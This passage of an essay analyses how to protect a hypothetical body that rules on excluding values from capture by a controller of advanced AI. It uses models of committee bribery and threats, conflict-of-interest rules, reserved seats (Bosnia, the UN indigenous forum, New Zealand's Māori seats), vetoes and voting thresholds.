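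In the model, an outsider wants a committee to approve a project. Approval is worth v to him and s to society, where s is equally likely to be anywhere between −S and S. The committee members are experts who can all see s, so a single honest one would be enough to make the right decision. The outsider can't see s, and he promises each of the n members a bribe b if the project passes. A member approves if s + αb is above zero, where α measures how corruptible that member is. Approval must be unanimous, so the result depends on the least corruptible member, whose α has an expected value of μₙ.

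If the outsider offers B in total, that member gets only B/n. His expected gain is the chance of approval multiplied by what he has left after paying:

[S + (μₙ/n)B]/2S × (v − B).

Starting from B = 0, a small bribe raises this only if μₙ/n > S/v, so the committee is safe once μₙ/n ≤ S/v. Adding members helps because each one gets a smaller share of the money, and because the most stubborn member of a large group is likely to be more stubborn than that of a small one.

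One example assumes that experts' corruptibility follows an exponential distribution with mean μ. The committee then needs at least √(μv/S) members, where v is the outsider's stake. With μ = 25, that is five members if v equals S and ten if v is four times S. If all experts are equally corruptible, the minimum rises to 25 and 100 members.

The risk of bribery depends on the outsider's stake relative to society's. An exclusion that would be disastrous for everyone else is expensive to buy, because members who care about the public need a larger bribe to accept it. The model suggests more danger from a ruling that benefits the controller greatly but looks nearly harmless to the members, such as one against a tiny creed whose resources the controller wants.

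Threats are harder to deter than bribes, because the outsider has to carry them out only if he loses. If carrying out his threats would cost him up to T, the condition becomes μₙ/n ≤ S/(v + T). If T is three times v, the committee of five has to grow to ten.

These results apply directly to forced exclusions, where the controller needs the panel's approval. But when exclusions must be unanimous, a controller who wants to block one needs to bribe only one member, and a larger panel gives the controller more members to approach.

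#### Secret members

Keeping the members' names secret can reduce the number of extra seats needed to prevent bribery. An outsider who doesn't know which experts are on the committee has to bribe the whole pool they come from. In the example with five members, one secret expert is enough if the pool has at least 25 people. With a smaller pool, it is better to publish the number of members but not their names. If the number were also secret, whoever appoints the committee would be tempted to save money by shrinking it, and the outsider would expect that and offer bribes. With a pool of nine, three unnamed members are as safe as five named ones.

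Name-Correa and Yildirim give the example of Olympic boxing and figure skating, where a computer has picked at random which judges' marks count. The body could similarly have 30 experts vote and then draw 15 of the votes in public. If an exclusion needs ten of the 15, someone who wanted to block it would have to bribe 11 of the 30 experts for an even chance of success, and 21 to be certain. If only 15 experts voted, bribing six would be enough to be certain.

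Surveillance would weaken the protection that secrecy gives members, as it weakens the secret ballot. Secrecy also prevents the public from checking members for conflicts of interest. The organisers could publish the whole pool of candidates, with everyone's declared interests, and keep secret only who is serving.

In the model, making members justify their votes also helps, because the outsider has to offer a larger bribe if a bad decision is hard or embarrassing to defend. But a bribed member could ask an AI to write a convincing justification, so defending the decision would soon take almost no effort. Questioning members in person, without devices, might keep bad decisions somewhat hard to defend.

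### When the controller employs the experts

In the model, the outsider has no prior ties to the committee, but a controller may already employ or fund many of the relevant experts. Whether the digital servants are wronged depends partly on what goes on inside their minds, and the people who build those minds will probably know most about that. Oweke points out that industry funds much AI research, which skews it towards commercial uses and away from effects on society. An expert who expects the controller to fund her laboratory's next grant has a reason to favour the controller even without a bribe.

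One extension of the model makes this more worrying. If learning about the project takes effort, only one member makes the effort, and the rest vote yes and leave the decision to that member. The outsider can't tell which member is informed, so he would have to bribe everyone, and this keeps the committee safe. A controller often could tell, because the informed member would be the one with access to its systems.

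The simplest remedy is to bar anyone with ties to AI developers. The European Union does this for the 60 experts who advise on enforcing its AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), they may have no conflicts of interest involving providers of AI systems, and each must publish a declaration of interests. But a strict ban also keeps out much of the best expertise. For the UN panel, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) suggested allowing at most three industry-linked experts in each working group and creating a separate council for industry. The body could let experts with ties to the controller testify and face questions but not vote.

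Besides disclosure, Tucker and colleagues propose that the UN panel have a standing committee on conflicts of interest, with rules on when members must step aside, and pooled funding, so that no donor's money is tied to a particular piece of work. Both would suit the body, as long as the controller does not supply most of the pool.

#### Several appointers

Several authorities can share the power to appoint members in two ways. Each authority can fill its own seats, as in Germany, where each chamber of parliament elects half the judges of the Constitutional Court. Or every member can need the approval of all the authorities, as at the International Court of Justice, where judges need a majority in both the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

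Requiring the authorities to approve every member jointly tends to produce moderate members, but it lets a controller with a say in the process reject its critics for every seat. Letting each authority fill its own seats produces more partisan members, but it limits the controller to its share. If five authorities appoint three members each and an exclusion takes ten votes, the controller would need one ally among the other four to block an exclusion and three to force one. If the concern is domination, separate seats are probably the better choice, provided that the other authorities don't depend on the controller.

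#### Jobs afterwards

A controller can also reward members after they leave, with a job, a grant or access to computing power. The body could ban members from accepting these, but the ban would have to last a long time, because a controller that gains a permanent ruling can easily wait a few years to reward the members. Many AI researchers would refuse to serve on those terms unless the body paid them a generous pension. Voeten's finding about insecure careers suggests that the pension, together with a non-renewable term, might work as well as the ban. Neither approach would stop a controller from rewarding a member's family or university.

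#### A lottery among the qualified

The organisers could also draw members at random from everyone who meets a published standard, so that nobody could pick all fifteen from one side of a divided profession. But if many people in the pool were on the controller's side, many of the panel would probably be too. The table shows how often a random panel of fifteen would include enough people on the controller's side to decide a ruling that takes ten votes.

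| Share of the pool on the controller's side | Chance that it can block an exclusion (6 or more) | Chance that it can force one (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | Under 0.01% |
| 20% | 6% | 0.01% |
| 30% | 28% | 0.4% |
| 40% | 60% | 3% |

Drawing experts by lottery from a qualified pool therefore protects well against forced exclusions even when the controller has many followers in the pool, but it protects against blocked exclusions only when the controller has few. The four employees of big technology companies on the UN panel are 10 percent of its members, but the share of AI researchers who depend on the industry for money is probably much higher.

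The organisers could draw part of the panel from fields that the controller has had little reason to fund, such as history, law, theology and medicine. If 40 percent of AI researchers but only 10 percent of these other experts were on the controller's side, a pool with equal numbers of each would cut the chance of the controller's side having a blocking minority from 60 percent to about 15 percent. The controller would then have a reason to start funding these other fields, so the organisers should leave out anyone it began funding after the plan was announced. They would also have to define "qualified" themselves, since a rule requiring recent experience with frontier AI systems could fill the pool with the controller's staff.

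## Guaranteeing seats to minority traditions

About four times in five, a panel of 105 people drawn by lottery would include no one from a tradition with 0.2 percent of humanity, and people appointing experts may overlook it. A guaranteed seat gives the tradition a place whatever its size.

A guaranteed seat lets a member of the tradition speak when others discuss its values, and it gives the body inside knowledge. A member from the community with the digital servants could explain whether the servants are essential to its way of life or only convenient. The member could also say whether the community would accept servants who could resign, a compromise that an outsider might never think to offer.

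The member can also warn people outside the body about a draft exclusion. A tradition with months of notice can look for allies, challenge the wording or change the practice. Such warnings conflict with the secrecy that protects members from bribes and threats, because everyone knows who holds a reserved seat. A reasonable rule would let the member publish every proposal and the evidence for it, but keep votes and discussions private.

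### Deciding which traditions count

To guarantee seats to minority traditions, the body must first decide which traditions count, which is close to deciding which values to exclude. If it denies a seat to a creed that endorses torture because of what its followers believe, it has ruled against them before hearing their case. It could instead use a test that ignores what a creed teaches, but a controller could exploit any such test.

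A numerical threshold for seats is less neutral than it seems. Seating every tradition with at least 1 percent of humanity would leave out Jews and Mormons, and it would reward splitting. A church with 5 percent that was friendly to the controller could reorganise itself as five churches and claim five seats, while the controller argued that all the branches of a rival faith were one tradition.

Self-registration lets in small traditions, but also anyone who can pay for followers. Suppose any group with 100,000 registered members gets a seat, and the controller pays recruits $20 a year each. A sponsored group then costs $2 million a year. If a body has 20 seats and needs 14 votes to exclude a value, seven such groups could block every exclusion for $14 million a year, about a hundredth of the estimated cost of doing it through small states. A controller could also sponsor sincere groups by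 finding small communities that already agree with it and paying for their offices, lawyers and recruitment.

A fixed list keeps out genuine new traditions along with sponsored ones. Early abolitionists, for example, would not have been on any list drawn up before they organised. Whoever controls advanced AI would also probably have a say in what the founders put on the list.

Under certification by others, existing members or an outside panel decide which applicants are genuine. Existing members have a reason to refuse newcomers, who would dilute their votes. A controller that influences the certifiers can admit its allies and reject other applicants on the pretext of missing paperwork.

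A designer can avoid much of this by giving a seat in each case to the people whose values the proposed exclusion targets, whatever anyone thinks of them. The torturers would get one too, which does little harm if the seat carries no vote. Followers should choose their own representative, since a controller would otherwise pick a bad one, and people who think the wording covers them should be able to join. Only standing seats with votes would then need a list. For those, the body could require a community to have existed before the founders announced the plan and to publish its funding sources.

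### Bosnia's three peoples

The constitution of Bosnia and Herzegovina, agreed at Dayton in 1995 to end a war, fixes the list of groups with guaranteed seats. It names Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs as "constituent peoples" and calls everyone else "Others". The House of Peoples, the second chamber of parliament, has five members from each of the three peoples, according to the European Court of Human Rights, and the three also share a collective presidency.

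Each people has a veto as well. Three of its five delegates can declare that a proposal would destroy a vital interest of their people, and the proposal then needs a majority among each people's delegates. If another people's delegates dispute the declaration, a commission with one delegate from each people has five days to settle it. If the commission fails, the matter goes to the Constitutional Court.

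Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, could not stand for the House of Peoples or the presidency, although Finci had headed the state's civil service agency. The Open Society Justice Initiative's *Sejdic and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* notes that the rule excludes members of 14 national minorities. In December 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the exclusion discriminated against both men, by 14 votes to 3 on the House of Peoples and 16 to 1 on the presidency, according to Wikipedia's *Sejdić and Finci v Bosnia and Herzegovina*.

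Bosnia has not carried out the 2009 judgment, and the people who would have to approve a change hold their seats because of the present rule. In *Kovačević v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2023), a chamber of the same court described reform as an outstanding obligation and found that the constituent peoples enjoyed a privileged position and were not endangered minorities. The Grand Chamber reheard the case and declared the complaint inadmissible in June 2025, which left the 2009 judgment in place.

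The founders of a body that rules on values would be tempted to do what the negotiators did at Dayton and guarantee seats to the groups most able to wreck the agreement, even though those groups need protection least.

Bosnia also shows how outsiders can decide who holds a reserved seat. People choose their own ethnic label, and in the part of the country where most Bosniaks and Croats live, any voter may vote for either the Bosniak or the Croat member of the presidency. Bosniaks outnumber Croats there, and Željko Komšić won the Croat seat four times between 2006 and 2022, largely with Bosniak votes and over the objections of the main Croat party. A controller could do the same to a rival tradition by organising enough outsiders entitled to vote for that tradition's member.

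### The Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues

The UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues advises the UN's Economic and Social Council. It has no fixed list of indigenous peoples, and the UN has never adopted an official definition of "indigenous". According to UN DESA, the UN's department for economic and social affairs, the Forum has 16 members who serve in a personal capacity for three years and can serve one more term. The Council elects eight of them from government nominees, and its President appoints the other eight after consulting indigenous organisations.

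The current members took their seats in January 2026. UN DESA's *Newly elected members to the UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues* (2025) names the eight from indigenous organisations, among them Amina Amharech of Morocco and Valentina Sovkina of Russia. The eight chosen by governments include a member from China, whose government maintains that the country has no indigenous peoples. The President of the Council is a government's ambassador, so a diplomat also makes the final choice of the indigenous members.

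The split still gives indigenous organisations more than they would get if governments filled every seat. A body could copy it by letting states nominate half its members and traditions the other half. If the body had sixteen members and an exclusion took eleven votes, either half could block an exclusion. A controller would need at least three members from the traditions' half to force an exclusion, but only six members from anywhere to block one.

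Indigenous peoples have found it easier to get seats on the UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues than to get its recommendations carried out. For the Forum's *A Systemic Assessment Report* (2026), current and former members surveyed more than 200 indigenous people, organisations and allies. About 66 percent thought the Forum very or somewhat effective in advancing indigenous rights, but 47.5 percent said that governments and UN agencies rarely carried out its recommendations, and only 6.1 percent thought there was a clear way to track them. The survey went out through established indigenous networks, and over 90 percent of respondents already knew the Forum, so the results are weak evidence of how people unfamiliar with it would see it.

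Access is unequal as well. Just over half of respondents had never attended a session in person. They cited travel costs most often (54.5 percent), then registration procedures, lack of information and visas. In written comments, people complained that the same organisations kept getting the places and the funding, that accreditation rules shut out newer community groups, and that officials of some states harassed participants. The Forum meets in New York, and in 2026 it called on the United States and other countries to uphold their commitments to participants who need visas. If the body met on the controller's territory, the controller could decide who attended without changing the membership rules.

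### New Zealand's Māori seats

Māori have had guaranteed seats in New Zealand's parliament since 1867. The number of seats now depends on what share of voters of Māori descent choose the Māori roll rather than the general roll. Officials multiply that share by the total population of Māori descent, including children, and divide the result by the average population of a general electorate in the South Island.

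For the 2026 election, general electorates in the South Island averaged 70,037 people, according to the Electoral Commission's *Working out how many electorates there should be*. The seven Māori electorates averaged 74,367, or about 520,600 people in all. Dividing 520,600 by 70,037 gives 7.43, which rounds down to seven seats. An eighth seat would have required about 4,700 more people. Each enrolled Māori voter counts for nearly two people in this formula, so fewer than 3,000 voters moving to the Māori roll would have been enough. In April 2026 alone, 2,370 voters moved to the Māori roll and 2,659 moved off it, according to the Electoral Commission's *Māori enrolment statistics* (2026).

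This method has an advantage over a fixed list because the people concerned decide how large their guarantee should be, and anyone who prefers to can vote with everybody else. A weakness is that voters declare their own descent, so when the seat calculation is near a rounding point, a controller could add or remove a seat by persuading a few thousand people to register differently.

Newer figures already justify at least eight seats, according to The Spinoff's *How many Māori seats should there be in parliament?* (2026), and there would be about 16 if every eligible voter joined the Māori roll. But a government bill to change the timing of boundary reviews would prevent any increase until at least 2032. A hostile majority can shrink a guarantee by delaying the next review while the population grows.

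The November 2026 election brought the seats under more direct attack. Te Pāti Māori, the Māori Party, won five of them, though its share of the nationwide party vote entitled it to only one seat in parliament. New Zealand lets a party keep such extra seats, called overhang seats, and enlarges parliament to fit them. *The final 2026 election results are in, but who actually won?* (MacManus, 2026) counts ten overhang seats, four for Te Pāti Māori and six for National, the largest party in the outgoing coalition.

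*David Seymour wants a Māori seats referendum as Chris Bishop warns* (Oliver, 2026) reports that the leader of ACT, one of National's partners, may demand a binding referendum on abolishing the Māori seats. *NZ First accused of race baiting for campaigning on referendum to scrap* (Te Ao Māori News, 2026) reports that ACT's deputy leader had asked earlier in the year why parliament should not abolish the seats by an ordinary law. The Greens want to entrench the seats, which would make them harder to abolish. National, ACT and New Zealand First won 65 of 130 seats, one short of a majority, so the outcome may depend on a fourth party.

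The seats may also reduce Māori influence elsewhere. Farrar (2026), in *Without the Māori seats, National would probably not have an overhang*, estimated from provisional results that National would have lost nine of its electorates if everyone on the Māori roll had voted in them, because the separate seats had moved many of its opponents' voters out of close races. National lost two of the nine anyway in the final count. State members of the body might likewise feel less need to speak up for a tradition that had its own seat.

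### Representing viewpoints instead of groups

In *Discursive Representation*, Dryzek and Niemeyer (2008) propose giving seats to viewpoints, which they call discourses. A discourse is a shared way of understanding an issue, including assumptions about what exists, who can act and why, and how people are related, along with characteristic metaphors. One person can hold parts of several discourses, and members of one group can hold different ones, so a single Catholic or Buddhist seat would hide many disagreements within that tradition.

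They want every relevant discourse in the room however few people hold it, partly because groups that start out leaning one way tend to end up at a more extreme version of the same position. Their main way of finding the discourses is Q methodology:

1. Researchers collect several hundred statements that people have made about the issue, and choose 35 to 60 that cover the range.
2. Several hundred people, chosen at random, sort the statements from "most agree" to "most disagree".
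3. A statistical technique called factor analysis finds patterns shared by many of the sortings. Each pattern is a discourse.
4. Each person gets a score for how closely their own sorting matches each discourse, with 100 for a perfect match. The people with the highest scores are candidates to represent it.

A study of Russia in the late 1990s used this method and found three discourses. People who held one of them, which the researchers called authoritarian development, rejected both the Soviet past and the post-communist present and hoped for prosperity under a disciplined autocracy. The two people who matched it best were a student and a construction worker. The construction worker claimed not to care about politics, and no organisation would have nominated him.

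A major advantage of allocating the body's guaranteed seats by viewpoint rather than by group is that sponsoring groups wins no extra seats, because fifty groups that repeat their sponsor's view still count as one viewpoint. It also means that nobody has to rule on which communities are genuine.

The power moves to the researchers, who choose the statements and decide how many patterns to keep. Dryzek and Niemeyer recognise the danger of an unaccountable elite of social scientists. They suggest using only statements from ordinary political talk, combining several methods, asking the chosen representatives whether the description fits them, and having citizens question the analysts in hearings. A controller could still flood public debate with AI-written text before the researchers collected their statements. The body could reduce that risk by using older material and paying two unconnected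 teams to do separate analyses.

Very small creeds are also easy to miss, since a random sample of 300 people would more often than not include nobody from a tradition with 0.2 percent of humanity. Researchers would have to seek out its members and interview them. Another problem is that a viewpoint has no community behind it, so its representative has nobody in particular to warn. These gaps suggest assigning the standing seats by viewpoint and giving an accused tradition its own seat for its case. *How to constitute global citizens' forums* (2024) also favours combining selection methods, using a proposed world assembly on genome editing as its example.

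### Voting in one's own case

A tradition's member will almost certainly vote against excluding it, so the body learns nothing from that vote. International bodies differ in how much weight such a vote carries. At the European Court of Human Rights, the judge elected for the accused state sits in the case. Bosnia's judge found nothing wrong with the rules for the House of Peoples, but hers was only one of seventeen votes. In the Security Council, the United States used its veto to block a resolution on Nicaragua that would have told it to obey a court.

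The effect of making the member step aside depends on how the body counts votes. Suppose it has fifteen members and an exclusion normally takes ten votes, or two-thirds.

| Members who step aside | If ten votes are always needed | If two-thirds of those voting are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 14 | 10 of 14 |
| 3 | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| 6 | Impossible | 6 of 9 |

When one member cannot vote, both rules give the same result as if that member had voted no. When several cannot vote, a controller could exploit either rule. Under the two-thirds rule, it could word a proposal so broadly that six likely opponents had a stake in the case and lost their votes. Under the rule of ten, six of its allies could claim a stake and make an exclusion impossible.

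The safest arrangement is probably for the tradition's member to hear everything, question witnesses and speak last, while a substitute drawn by lot casts the vote, so that the number of voters never changes. Dryzek and Niemeyer propose something similar, with people strongly attached to one viewpoint making their case to a chamber of people who each see merit in several. The rule has to bind the controller too, including when the case concerns its own AI workers.

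A defender of the accused tradition could object that the other members also have a stake, because they might divide its share among themselves if it were excluded. This is a serious objection, and I think the answer is to put the share into a reserve that no member can draw on. The others would then gain nothing by voting to exclude, and the body could return the share if it later reversed its decision.

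### A seat, a delay or a veto

A tradition could have a veto as well as a voice. A suspensive veto would let it delay a ruling or send it back once, much as Britain's House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year. A full veto would let it block a ruling permanently. The table is again based on fifteen members and a ten-vote rule.

| The tradition's power | What the controller needs to force an exclusion | What the controller needs to block one |
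|---|---|---|
| Seat alone | Ten votes | Six votes |
| Suspensive veto | Ten votes, then ten again a year later | Six votes, or one veto holder for a year's delay |
| Full veto | Ten votes and the tradition's consent | Six votes, or one veto holder |

A full veto protects its holder completely, but it also helps a controller that wants to protect itself, because the controller needs only one veto holder to give in. Suppose each holder has a 10 percent chance of giving in, independently of the others. With ten holders, the chance that at least one gives in is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent, and with twenty it is 88 percent. Poland's old parliament was the extreme case, since any single member could stop a law.

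Bosnia limits its veto to vital interests, but exclusion threatens a vital interest almost by definition, so the same limit would rule out few vetoes in this body. The philosopher Iris Marion Young argued that oppressed groups should be able to veto policies that affect them. Dryzek and Niemeyer see no justification for extending this veto to the representatives of discourses, which fits their view that discourses have no moral standing apart from the people who hold them.

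The suspensive veto looks like the best of the three. It gives the tradition time to find allies and outsiders time to check the evidence, and a controller that captures the veto holder gains only a year's delay. The effects of AI persuasion would also have time to fade, unless the controller renewed them. The body should allow one delay per case, not one per tradition, or twelve sponsored groups could hold up a ruling for twelve years. During the delay, it should also freeze the accused tradition's share and forbid the disputed practice, so that the torturers could not spend the year arming themselves or finding victims.

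Some designers will think a year's delay is too little when the loss could last for millions of years. They could give every recognised tradition a full veto, but then a creed like the torturers' could never be excluded once it had a seat, and the dispute would return to which traditions to recognise.

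## Setting the vote needed to exclude

Reserved seats and delays affect how a case reaches a vote, but the outcome still depends on how many votes an exclusion needs. If the body has n members and an exclusion takes q votes, a controller has to win over q members to force an exclusion, or n − q + 1 to block one, since that leaves fewer than q in favour. *Unlocking Democratic Efficiency* (Lazrak and Zhang, 2025) uses the same two numbers for any committee that chooses between adopting a reform and keeping things as they are.

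The table applies them to bodies the size of one senate of Germany's Constitutional Court (8 members), the UN's AI panel (40), the Global Citizens' Assembly (105) and the UN General Assembly (193).

| Members | Simple majority | Two-thirds | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 to force, 4 to block | 6 to force, 3 to block | 8 to force, 1 to block |
| 40 | 21 to force, 20 to block | 27 to force, 14 to block | 40 to force, 1 to block |
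| 105 | 53 to force, 53 to block | 70 to force, 36 to block | 105 to force, 1 to block |
| 193 | 97 to force, 97 to block | 129 to force, 65 to block | 193 to force, 1 to block |

In a body of n members, the number of votes needed to force an exclusion and the number needed to block one always add up to n + 1, so raising the first by one lowers the second by one. In a body of 40, moving from a simple majority to two-thirds raises the votes needed to exclude an unpopular tradition from 21 to 27. It gives the controller the same added protection when somebody proposes to exclude the values behind its own digital workforce.

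The trade-off gets worse if the controller already has some votes. If it has six of the 40, it needs 15 more to force an exclusion by simple majority and 14 more to block one. Under a two-thirds rule, it needs 21 more to force one and only eight more to block one.

Requiring a second chamber to agree also makes exclusions easier to block, as with the EU's double majority. Suppose a panel of 40 experts and a panel of 105 people drawn by lottery must each approve an exclusion by two-thirds. Forcing an exclusion takes 27 + 70 = 97 votes, the same as in a single chamber of 145. Blocking it takes 14 votes instead of 49, because the controller can pick the smaller panel. A controller trying to exclude a rival's values must win over two different kinds of people, which may be harder than the count suggests, but blocking an exclusion requires winning over only one of the two groups.

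A designer could try to set the threshold by what each aim is worth to the controller. Let F be the value it puts on a forced exclusion and B the value it puts on a blocked one, and suppose every vote costs the same. The two aims are equally hard to afford when q/(n − q + 1) = F/B, which gives

q = (n + 1) · F/(F + B).

A two-thirds rule is therefore right for a controller that cares twice as much about removing a rival's values as about protecting its own. A controller with a workforce of digital minds could easily have the opposite priorities. If B is twice F, the formula lets about a third of the members exclude a tradition, and no minority would join a body with that rule. So the threshold alone can't prevent blocked exclusions, and the designer has to look for other ways to make blocking harder.

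### Buying a decision for nothing

The formula also assumes that buying a vote costs money, but *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) shows that an outsider can sometimes control a committee's decision without paying anything.

Three neighbours own a green area together. A developer wants to buy it cheaply and cover it with houses, which would leave each neighbour worse off by L. Two yes votes are enough to sell. Without payment, all three would vote no. The developer promises each of them a penny for voting yes, plus L if that vote is pivotal. Each neighbour then faces these results.

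| How the other two vote | If she votes no | If she votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both no | Nothing | A penny |
| One yes, one no | Nothing | Loses L, receives L and a penny |
| Both yes | Loses L | Loses L, receives a penny |

Voting yes leaves her a penny better off in every row. All three reason this way, so the vote is three to nil and no one's vote is pivotal. The developer keeps every promise and pays three pennies for land that the neighbours would have refused to sell. Talking beforehand doesn't help them, because each still does better by voting yes, whatever the others agree to do.

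A single owner would never have sold for less than L, so in this case a committee is cheaper to corrupt than one person. The developer also wins no matter how little she gains from the sale or how much the neighbours lose.

Dal Bó shows that the trick works for a committee of any size and under any rule short of unanimity. The buyer needs one more acceptance than the threshold, so that the decision would pass even if any one member voted no. In a body of 40 with a two-thirds rule, that means 28 offers. Under unanimity every yes is pivotal, so every member can claim the full L and the buyer has to pay 40 times L.

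Requiring unanimity also makes an exclusion easiest to block, because a single no vote is enough. The controller can promise two members a penny each for voting no, plus full compensation to either one whose vote alone stops the exclusion. Both then vote no, so neither vote alone is decisive and the controller pays only two pennies. Under any rule between the extremes, including simple majorities and two-thirds, a controller that can make these offers could get either result for almost nothing.

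Members who cannot be bribed change this. If the buyer needs the vote of every member who can be bribed, each of them is pivotal again and charges full price. Here is how many unbribable members a body of 40 needs for that to happen.

| Rule | To protect against a forced exclusion | To protect against a blocked exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority (21 votes) | 19 | 20 |
| Two-thirds (27 votes) | 13 | 26 |
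| Unanimity (40 votes) | 0 | 39 |

If excluding a value takes a two-thirds vote, a third of the members must be honest to prevent the dishonest members from forcing an exclusion on their own, and about two-thirds must be honest to prevent them from blocking one on their own.

The model makes the strong assumptions that the buyer can see how everyone voted, that members believe she will pay, and that she has no competitor. Dal Bó notes that free capture disappears when a second buyer makes offers, though it can return if entering the contest costs even a little. Japan gave extra aid for years to its supporters in the whaling dispute, so some real buyers do pay. A controller of advanced AI would meet the assumptions better than Japan did. It could observe members closely, nobody would doubt that it could afford the large payment it expects never to make, and it may have no rival rich enough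 to bid against it.

### Secret ballots, blame and pacts

In Dal Bó's model, a secret ballot restores the full price of buying the vote. A buyer who can't see individual votes can pay only for the result, so she has to fully compensate the smallest majority that can carry the vote. That costs 2L for the three neighbours and 27L in the body of 40. A buyer who sees the votes but can offer only a fixed sum for a yes and nothing for a no has to pay the same.

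Open voting also has an advantage, because members can be blamed for their votes. Suppose each neighbour also loses A by being seen to vote yes, whatever the result. The buyer then picks the cheaper of two options. She can pay all three neighbours A each and promise L on top for a pivotal vote, which comes to 3A, or she can buy two of them outright for 2(L + A).

If the ballot is secret, the people who sent the members can't tell who took a bribe. Dal Bó assumes that they replace every member after a bad decision, so the buyer has to pay 2(L + A). With L = 10 and A = 1, the buyer pays 3 if the vote is open and 22 if it is secret. With L = 1 and A = 10, the buyer pays 22 either way. Open voting is as safe as secret voting only when A is at least twice L, meaning that members fear blame for their vote at least twice as much as they mind the decision itself. Open voting is then the better choice,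 because the people who sent the members can remove the corrupt ones and keep the rest.

This fits ordinary practice fairly well. Citizens in a general election answer to nobody for their votes and cast them in secret, while legislators answer to voters and usually vote in public. Dal Bó adds that the people holding members to account must judge well, because publicity makes capture easier if they reward bad votes. This condition is hard to meet in exclusion rulings, because the public may hate the tradition being judged. A member who defended a small and widely disliked creed would suffer for it at home, and the controller would benefit from that pressure without having to apply it.

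Members drawn by lottery have no constituents, so they should vote in secret. Secrecy is also the better default for government delegates, although the choice looks closer because public votes let constituents hold them accountable. Dal Bó describes how a buyer can get around that accountability by making the pivotal promise to whole constituencies instead of to their representatives. If the controller offers a country medicines or computing power in exchange for its delegate's vote, the voters at home have no reason to punish the delegate. In a mixed body, secrecy has to cover everyone, because publishing some votes makes the others easier to guess.

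Surveillance could reverse that advice, because the controller might then see votes that stay secret from everyone else. Dal Bó remarks in a footnote that open votes are strictly better when the buyer has a spy, because they let the public know as much as the buyer does. A designer who doubts that members can hide their votes from the controller should publish the votes.

#### Agreements among the members

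Members could also protect themselves by contract. If they agree beforehand that anyone who votes yes must pay the others a large sum, the buyer has to cover that sum as well, and the members can raise it until buying votes is no longer worthwhile for her. Dal Bó suggests that political parties exist partly to impose this kind of discipline. The contract works only if members have enough money to pay the penalty and a way to enforce it. Members of the body would mostly lack both, and the controller is likely to be richer than all of them together.

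Lazrak and Zhang study members who promise to pay one another if the vote goes a certain way. In their model, members adopt any reform whose total benefits exceed its total costs, with the keenest supporters paying the lukewarm ones not to defect. The result depends on a norm that nobody withdraws a promise without the recipient's consent. It is also less reassuring when one member is the controller. If the controller would pay more for an exclusion than everyone else together would pay to stop it, the exclusion counts as efficient, and the trading would lead members to adopt it.

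A less burdensome protection is to let members change the voting rule. Dal Bó adds a first stage in which members vote in secret on whether to decide the coming proposal by unanimity. If M votes are enough to make that switch, the buyer has to compensate n − M + 1 of the n members in full to prevent it. That is only one member if the switch needs everyone's consent, and all of them if any single member can demand unanimity, though that gives every member a veto.

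A setting between these, with almost no downside for the designer, is to require as many members to demand unanimity as it takes to block an exclusion, which is 14 in a body of 40 with a two-thirds rule. Those 14 could already have stopped the exclusion, so whoever controls them gains no new way to block. But by Dal Bó's formula, forcing an exclusion now costs 40 − 14 + 1 = 27 full payments instead of a few pennies. The first vote has to stay secret even if the second is open, because a buyer who can see the first vote can make pivotal promises about it too.

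### Paying more members than necessary

Promises of payment that depend on how everyone else votes are complicated and may be hard to make credible. *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) leaves them out of its model. Instead, a buyer publicly offers a fixed sum for a yes vote. Members dislike the proposal by different amounts, and each knows only their own. The buyer wants to be certain of winning even if the members coordinate on the response that is worst for her.

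Suppose again that there are three members, two votes are enough, and each member's loss is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the buyer approaches two members, each knows that the proposal needs both of them, so she has to offer each the maximum loss of 1, for a total of 2. If she approaches all three, a member's vote decides the outcome only when exactly one of the other two accepts. If members accept when their loss is below v, the chance of that is 2v(1 − v), and a member whose loss is exactly v expects to lose 2v²(1 − v) by accepting. This expected loss is largest, at 8/27, when v = 2/3. Offering just above 8/27 to each of the three therefore always works, and it costs about 0.89 in total, less than half as much as buying two.

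Louis-Sidois and Musolff prove that the cheapest campaign always involves bribing at least 1.5q − 1 members, where q is the number of votes required, or every member if the committee is smaller than that. Under a two-thirds rule, this means bribing practically everyone. They also find that if a committee and its threshold grow in the same proportion, the cost of capture grows by less, except under unanimity, where it grows in the same proportion.

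Their formula for losses spread evenly between 0 and 1 gives the cost of forcing an exclusion. The cost of blocking one assumes that a block means buying n − q + 1 no votes from members who would lose from the block. Both costs in this table are in units of the most that any one member could lose.

| Members | Force at two-thirds | Block at two-thirds | Force at unanimity | Block at unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
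| 8 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 8 | 0.4 |
| 40 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 40 | 0.4 |
| 105 | 5.8 | 2.9 | 105 | 0.4 |
| 193 | 7.9 | 3.9 | 193 | 0.4 |

Under a two-thirds rule, a body of 193 costs about four times as much to capture as a body of 8, although it has 24 times as many members. Extra members were a strong defence in Name-Correa and Yildirim's model of expert committees, but that model required unanimous approval. With any lower threshold, protection against being bought grows much more slowly than membership.

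Bribery also costs the controller more if it approaches members privately. They can't be sure that it has bribed more people than it needs, so each holds out for the full loss. Forcing an exclusion in the body of 105 then costs 70 instead of 5.8. A buyer therefore wants members to know about her other offers. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, an earlier working paper by Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2019), illustrates this with the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa, who escaped conviction in 1962 and later went to prison for jury tampering. According to a former associate, Hoffa tried to reach as many jurors as possible and kept making offers after one juror had reported him. Another juror considered help with a promotion sufficient payment.

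This suggests that members who receive an offer should report it confidentially to an investigator, because announcing it to the whole body might advertise the controller's offer to other members.

Louis-Sidois and Musolff's 2019 paper recommends combining a high threshold with members of very different backgrounds, because a buyer finds it harder to predict what they will accept. The 2024 paper adds that when members vote one after another, the early ones can take the money and leave the later ones to stop the proposal. Sequential voting halves the cost of a forced exclusion in a body of 105, from 5.8 to 2.9, but raises it from 1.9 to 2.7 in a body of eight. A large body should therefore vote simultaneously.

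### Party bans in Germany and Turkey
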